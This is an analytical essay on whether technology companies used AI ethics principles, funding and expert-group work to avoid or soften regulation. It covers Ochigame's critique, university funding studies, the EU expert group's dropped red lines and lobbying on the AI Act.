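Rodrigo Ochigame makes the fullest argument that the companies used ethics to avoid regulation in a 2019 essay in The Intercept. He distinguishes three ways the law can treat a technology, using face recognition as his main example.

| What the law does | Example | Large companies' position, according to Ochigame |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves companies to follow their own principles | A company chooses to test its face recognition for bias | Support |
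| Requires technical changes that hardly affect profits | A state makes such tests compulsory | Support |
| Restricts or bans the technology | A city forbids its police to use face recognition | Oppose |

In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their city governments from using facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias, most notably in Washington state. Ochigame writes that some large companies may prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance specialists and smaller competitors can't.

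He then argues that paying for research on bias and fairness helped the companies by drawing attention to a problem they could fix. A seller can improve face recognition software that often misidentifies Black women, but better software makes it easier for police to follow anyone through a city. In his account, universities added credibility to the view that bias was the problem.

Ochigame illustrates this with Cynthia Dwork, who was lead author on a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork told him that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising, and that her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building an advertising system and would profit from a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame considers her sincere. The example is weaker than he suggests, because a company whose advertising system doesn't discriminate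 avoids legal trouble by obeying the law, which is what lawmakers want.

Ochigame claims both that companies promoted ethics to avoid strict laws and that this delayed or weakened those laws. Either claim could be true without the other, since a cynical campaign may fail and sincere researchers may help to delay a law. Ochigame himself writes that the companies succeeded in shaping research whatever the people involved intended.

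Some of the best evidence about the companies' motives comes from researchers who observed ethics work in Silicon Valley. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* quotes their finding that people at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation needed to "stave off increased governmental regulation". This is close to an admission, but it may exaggerate what companies wanted, because ethics specialists who need a budget have good reason to tell managers that their work will keep regulators away.

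Biologists set a precedent in the 1970s, when they worried that the public would demand a say in genetic engineering and met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants presented the remaining questions as technical ones that only biologists could answer. AI researchers met at the same place in 2017 and produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.

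Ochigame's essay divided people who study the harms of technology. Some thought he ignored the many scholars and activists who had worked on ethics to expose companies. Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, called the essay "all the way correct". Several who agreed with him said they had never called their own work "ethical AI". Part of the disagreement was therefore about what the term meant, and the charge is most plausible as a criticism of what companies did and paid for.

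### The case for the companies

The companies had a reasonable argument for writing principles before governments wrote laws. AI was changing quickly, few legislators understood it, and a law passed too early might have addressed the wrong problem. A company can adopt a rule in weeks and apply it in every country where it operates. Most respondents to the White House's 2016 request for comments also thought it was too soon for broad regulation.

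Principles can also lead to laws. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that European commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that a future European law on AI would draw on the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that the Commission used five of the group's seven requirements in the law it proposed in 2021, but considered environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act".

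Belfield also describes how employees and researchers demanded ethical limits that their employers had not offered. His most prominent example is Project Maven. In April 2018, 50 researchers also refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop such weapons. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

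Belfield attributes these successes partly to a shared culture and partly to a shortage of AI specialists. Newcomers to the field could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and companies could not easily replace them. He quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that researchers should "vote with their feet" and that individually they had "a lot of power". This power let them hold their managers to published principles.

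Thousands of employees had to push managers to act on ethics, which is a serious objection to the charge. Managers would not have needed that pressure if ethics had been only a public relations campaign. But Belfield mostly chose cases in which activists won something, and he is an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, which he counts among the community's achievements. He also reports that journalists revealed Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, two months after Google published its AI Principles. Two employees wrote that organising against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

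Belfield expected activists to have fewer opportunities as the terms of debate became fixed, and thought supporters of military work might become better organised. Google's classified military contract of 2026 fits that forecast. Even if staff won real changes in 2018, their success depended on a labour market that could become less favourable to them, whereas a law would have stayed in force.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti raises a different objection in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), warning against treating ethics as worthless because companies misuse the word. Her longer version of the argument, in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), uses surveillance to show what moral reasoning can do. Someone who thinks surveillance is wrong because it leads to discrimination may want rules that reduce discrimination, while someone who thinks secretly watching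 people denies them equal respect may want surveillance banned. The choice between a mild law and a strict one is therefore an ethical question, and people who campaign for bans are doing ethics too.

Bietti concludes that the companies' ethics efforts are "by and large wrong", because a company's need for profit limits the answers it can accept. In her view, an ethics board needs more than varied members, and its decisions must be able to constrain Google when money is at stake. None of the boards Google is known to have set up for its current products has clearly had that power.

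### Company money in universities

Ochigame's claim that companies used universities to gain credibility is easier to test than his claim about motive. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to find out whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including IBM, Google and Apple. It counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

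| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases | Possible share of all professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column gives the range that the missing data allow. The lower figure assumes companies funded none of the professors whose funding is unknown, and the higher figure assumes they funded all of them.

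Company money was common, but ethics researchers were no more likely to have received it than AI researchers in general. This is what one would expect if companies funded AI departments without singling out ethicists. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and support for doctoral studies, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some link to the companies. However, this count treats a summer internship ten years earlier the same as a current grant.

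Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies to the tobacco industry, which funded the Council for Tobacco Research from the 1950s. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Many of the papers were good, but most had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects and refused any that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The public learned of this only when lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their files in the 1990s.

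No files comparable to the tobacco industry's exist for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to distort research. They think money can influence researchers anyway, because a professor who needs a grant will tend to propose work that the donor likes. They acknowledge that four elite universities do not represent all of academia and that technology has done people far more good than tobacco. They also point out that Google accepted part of their reasoning when it questioned research critical of the company because its rival Oracle had funded the group behind it.

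There is more direct evidence of influence inside Google, which told some of its researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" about its technology. But a company has much more control over what its employees publish than over what professors publish. Testing whether grants have a similar effect would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same product, and Abdalla and Abdalla recorded only who received money.

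### Do codes of ethics change decisions?

If published rules changed what engineers do, they could prevent some harm even when a company had adopted them for selfish reasons. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether one such code changed developers' decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code.

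Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. In one, they could copy their employer's data to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11, for students or for professionals.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of the others, but even that gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, which may have made them more careful.

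McNamara and colleagues did find a difference on one dilemma, which resembled the scandal over diesel cars whose software cheated in emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards was willing to write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing. The scandal may have made those 19 more cautious, or students who follow the news may be more cautious to begin with.

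These results weaken the idea that a company can improve its products simply by giving engineers a list of principles. They are less relevant to Google's review process, because Google's reviewers could recommend stopping a project whatever the engineers thought. A better test would compare similar projects that did and did not go through such a review.

### OpenAI's language of safety

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. In 2024, the peak year for both terms, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. A larger share of its research publications, 31 of 180, contained the word.

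Wilfley and colleagues interpret this as ethics washing, since OpenAI's emphasis on safety and risk leaves out questions of justice and the people its products affect. But OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, which makes it an odd example of a company using ethics to avoid regulation. It could also write about discrimination or jobs without using the word "ethics". Companies may now make their public promises mainly in the language of safety, and a search for ethics washing that looks only for the word "ethics" would miss those promises.

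Counting words cannot show whether OpenAI kept its promises or whether its language influenced lawmakers. Those questions require looking at what companies asked governments to do.

### What IBM, Google and Apple asked for

IBM and Google publicly called for regulation in January 2020, a month before the European Commission published a White Paper on AI. Under IBM's proposal, which it called "precision regulation", governments would regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than the technology as a whole. Companies would appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, tell people when they were dealing with AI, explain its decisions and test it for bias.

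This is almost exactly the mild law that Ochigame had described the month before. It would also have suited IBM, which already had an ethics board, a scheme for documenting AI systems and a free toolkit for measuring bias, while competitors would have had to catch up. A bank's customers would still benefit from an explanation whoever profited from the rule, so IBM's advantage doesn't make the proposal bad.

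Sundar Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI needed regulation and that governments should balance its potential harms against its benefits. He suggested building on existing laws, such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. In Brussels that month, he said he was open to a temporary ban on face recognition. His openness to a ban does not fit Ochigame's scheme, but Google had already decided not to sell a general-purpose face recognition service, so a ban would have hurt it less than Microsoft or Amazon.

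The accusation applies least to Apple, which published no AI principles until 2024 and so could hardly have used them to hold off a law in the late 2010s. Tim Cook also called for binding regulation in 2018, in the form of a comprehensive US privacy law. But that law would have been harder on Apple's rivals than on Apple, just as IBM's and Google's proposals would have been harder on their rivals than on them.

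These requests show that the companies did not oppose all regulation. They also suggest that a company's business affects its view of a law more than its ethics do. IBM had used its 2018 principles to argue against laws it disliked.

### The European expert group

The best-documented case of companies weakening an ethics text took place in Brussels. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of experts to write AI ethics guidelines and recommend policies. Klöver and Fanta counted 52 members, of whom 23 came from companies, including Google and IBM, and three from industry associations. Only four were specialists in ethics. EUobserver later counted 56 members, again with 26 from business, along with 21 academics, six from civil society and three from public agencies. Internal documents showed that the Commission had originally planned to include fewer companies and more civil society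 groups.

EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a chair that Google funded. Both said the money had not affected their work for the group. Access Now also took money from technology companies, yet it pushed for strict limits, so funding did not determine a member's position.

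The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and drew up a list. Metzinger says that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the former Nokia executive who chaired the group, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger also says that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, used the term "critical concerns" instead.

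Metzinger is the main source for the threat, but Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, also described pressure. She said that the head of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association whose members include Google and Apple, had worked to get the term "red lines" removed. The head of DIGITALEUROPE declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger (2019) told a meeting at the European Parliament that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated".

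Academics as well as industry members got material removed by threatening to withdraw, though they objected to different things. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control. Floridi and another academic, Virginia Dignum, said they would withdraw unless the group removed the section, and the group reduced it to a footnote.

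Even so, the guidelines were more detailed than most companies' principles. They asked developers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it, and to explain decisions that greatly affect people's lives. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called them a compromise "of which I am not proud" but the best text on the subject in the world.

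Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing possible laws in November 2018 because it feared missing a tight deadline for its ethics guidelines. This delayed the work on law, though only by about five months. Nobody has shown that the companies arranged the delay, but they benefited from it.

According to the European Commission, the group later made 33 policy recommendations, including a ban on using AI to score people on a mass scale. Two months after the White Paper came out in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The Commission was therefore also responsible for the White Paper's weaknesses.

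Industry found the group's last report more reassuring. In July 2020, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) announced that the experts had found European citizens "well protected from potential harm or discrimination" and had identified a lack of skills, data and digital infrastructure as the main obstacles. Ethics work might weaken the case for a law by letting a trade association cite an official expert group as evidence that people are already safe. The Commission still proposed a law nine months after the announcement.

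### The red lines in law

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. The Act covers several of the uses that the expert group had refused to call non-negotiable.

| Use that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out | Treatment in the AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens on their behaviour | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
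| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
| AI that hides what it is | Generally allowed, but people must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the law excludes military uses |

By removing the red lines from a voluntary text in 2019, the companies may have made the later bans narrower, but they did not prevent them. The AI Act was also not unusually slow to pass. It took about three years from proposal to adoption, compared with more than four for the General Data Protection Regulation.

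The companies' voluntary ethics work did not satisfy all lawmakers. Some American cities banned face recognition in 2019, while the companies were publishing principles and fairness tools. IBM later faced a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data.

### Lobbying on the AI Act

Once a European law was certain, companies tried to limit what it covered. In November 2023, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) supported the original plan to regulate high-risk uses, "not specific technologies". It opposed treating all general-purpose software as high-risk, a rule that would have affected large general models such as Google's. A group of trade associations, including CCIA, which represents technology companies, asked for narrowly defined bans and no strict requirements on the "basic building blocks" of AI.

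These positions match Ochigame's prediction that companies would accept mild laws and resist restrictive ones. But the associations argued mainly that strict rules would overlap with existing law and soon become outdated, and companies can make those arguments without any ethics programme. Although their lobbying is good evidence of what they wanted, it is therefore weak evidence that ethics programmes helped them get it.

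The final law did include duties for providers of general models, and the Commission appointed 13 experts to write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. About 1,000 participants could comment. According to Euronews (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found from interviews and lobbying papers that companies developing the models had "structural advantages", including separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups. The two groups concluded that the companies had weakened the rules.

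Such workshops make practical sense because the developers know most about their models and would have to follow the code. But that knowledge also gives them more influence than a charity that can only comment on a draft. In March 2025, civil society groups protested in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that the third draft had moved some risks to an appendix of voluntary measures. Industry groups were also unhappy with that draft (Kroet, 2025), so they had not got everything they wanted.

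European lawmakers began revising the AI Act before all of it had taken effect. In a 2026 text, the Council of the EU said that technical standards were late and that complying with the law was more burdensome than expected. In April, member states opposed some of the European Parliament's changes, including one that would have exempted certain products containing AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament*. Companies had long complained about the burden, but the late standards were a problem even for those willing to comply.

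### Motive and effect

Ochigame was largely right about what the companies wanted. IBM asked for laws that matched its existing practices, and associations representing Google and Apple opposed broader rules. Pichai's openness to a temporary ban is the main exception. The expert group's work also supports a narrower version of Ochigame's charge, because industry members used their place in an ethics project to remove limits that might have become law.

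The evidence does not show that companies created their ethics programmes to avoid regulation. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board in 2014, before there was much prospect of an AI law, and Google wrote its principles under pressure from its staff. Avoiding regulation was probably one motive among several, and a stronger one for executives and lobbyists than for the researchers who did the work. In 2025, Google removed its exclusions for weapons and surveillance, which it could have cited as a reason not to regulate it. This suggests that by then it valued them less than the freedom to take new contracts.

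The claim that the ethics work affected regulation is the least certain. Companies had far larger lobbying operations than ethics teams, and governments had their own reasons to avoid strict rules, such as hoping to attract investment. The five-month pause in Brussels is the only delay anyone has traced directly to work on ethics.

Company files could settle much of the question of motive, as they did for tobacco companies. The most useful would be messages in which managers approved budgets for ethics work, and notes that lobbyists took into meetings with officials. To measure the effect on regulation, researchers could check how often lawmakers cited company principles when they dropped or softened a proposed rule. They could also compare laws on technologies where companies promoted voluntary ethics with laws on similar technologies where companies did not.
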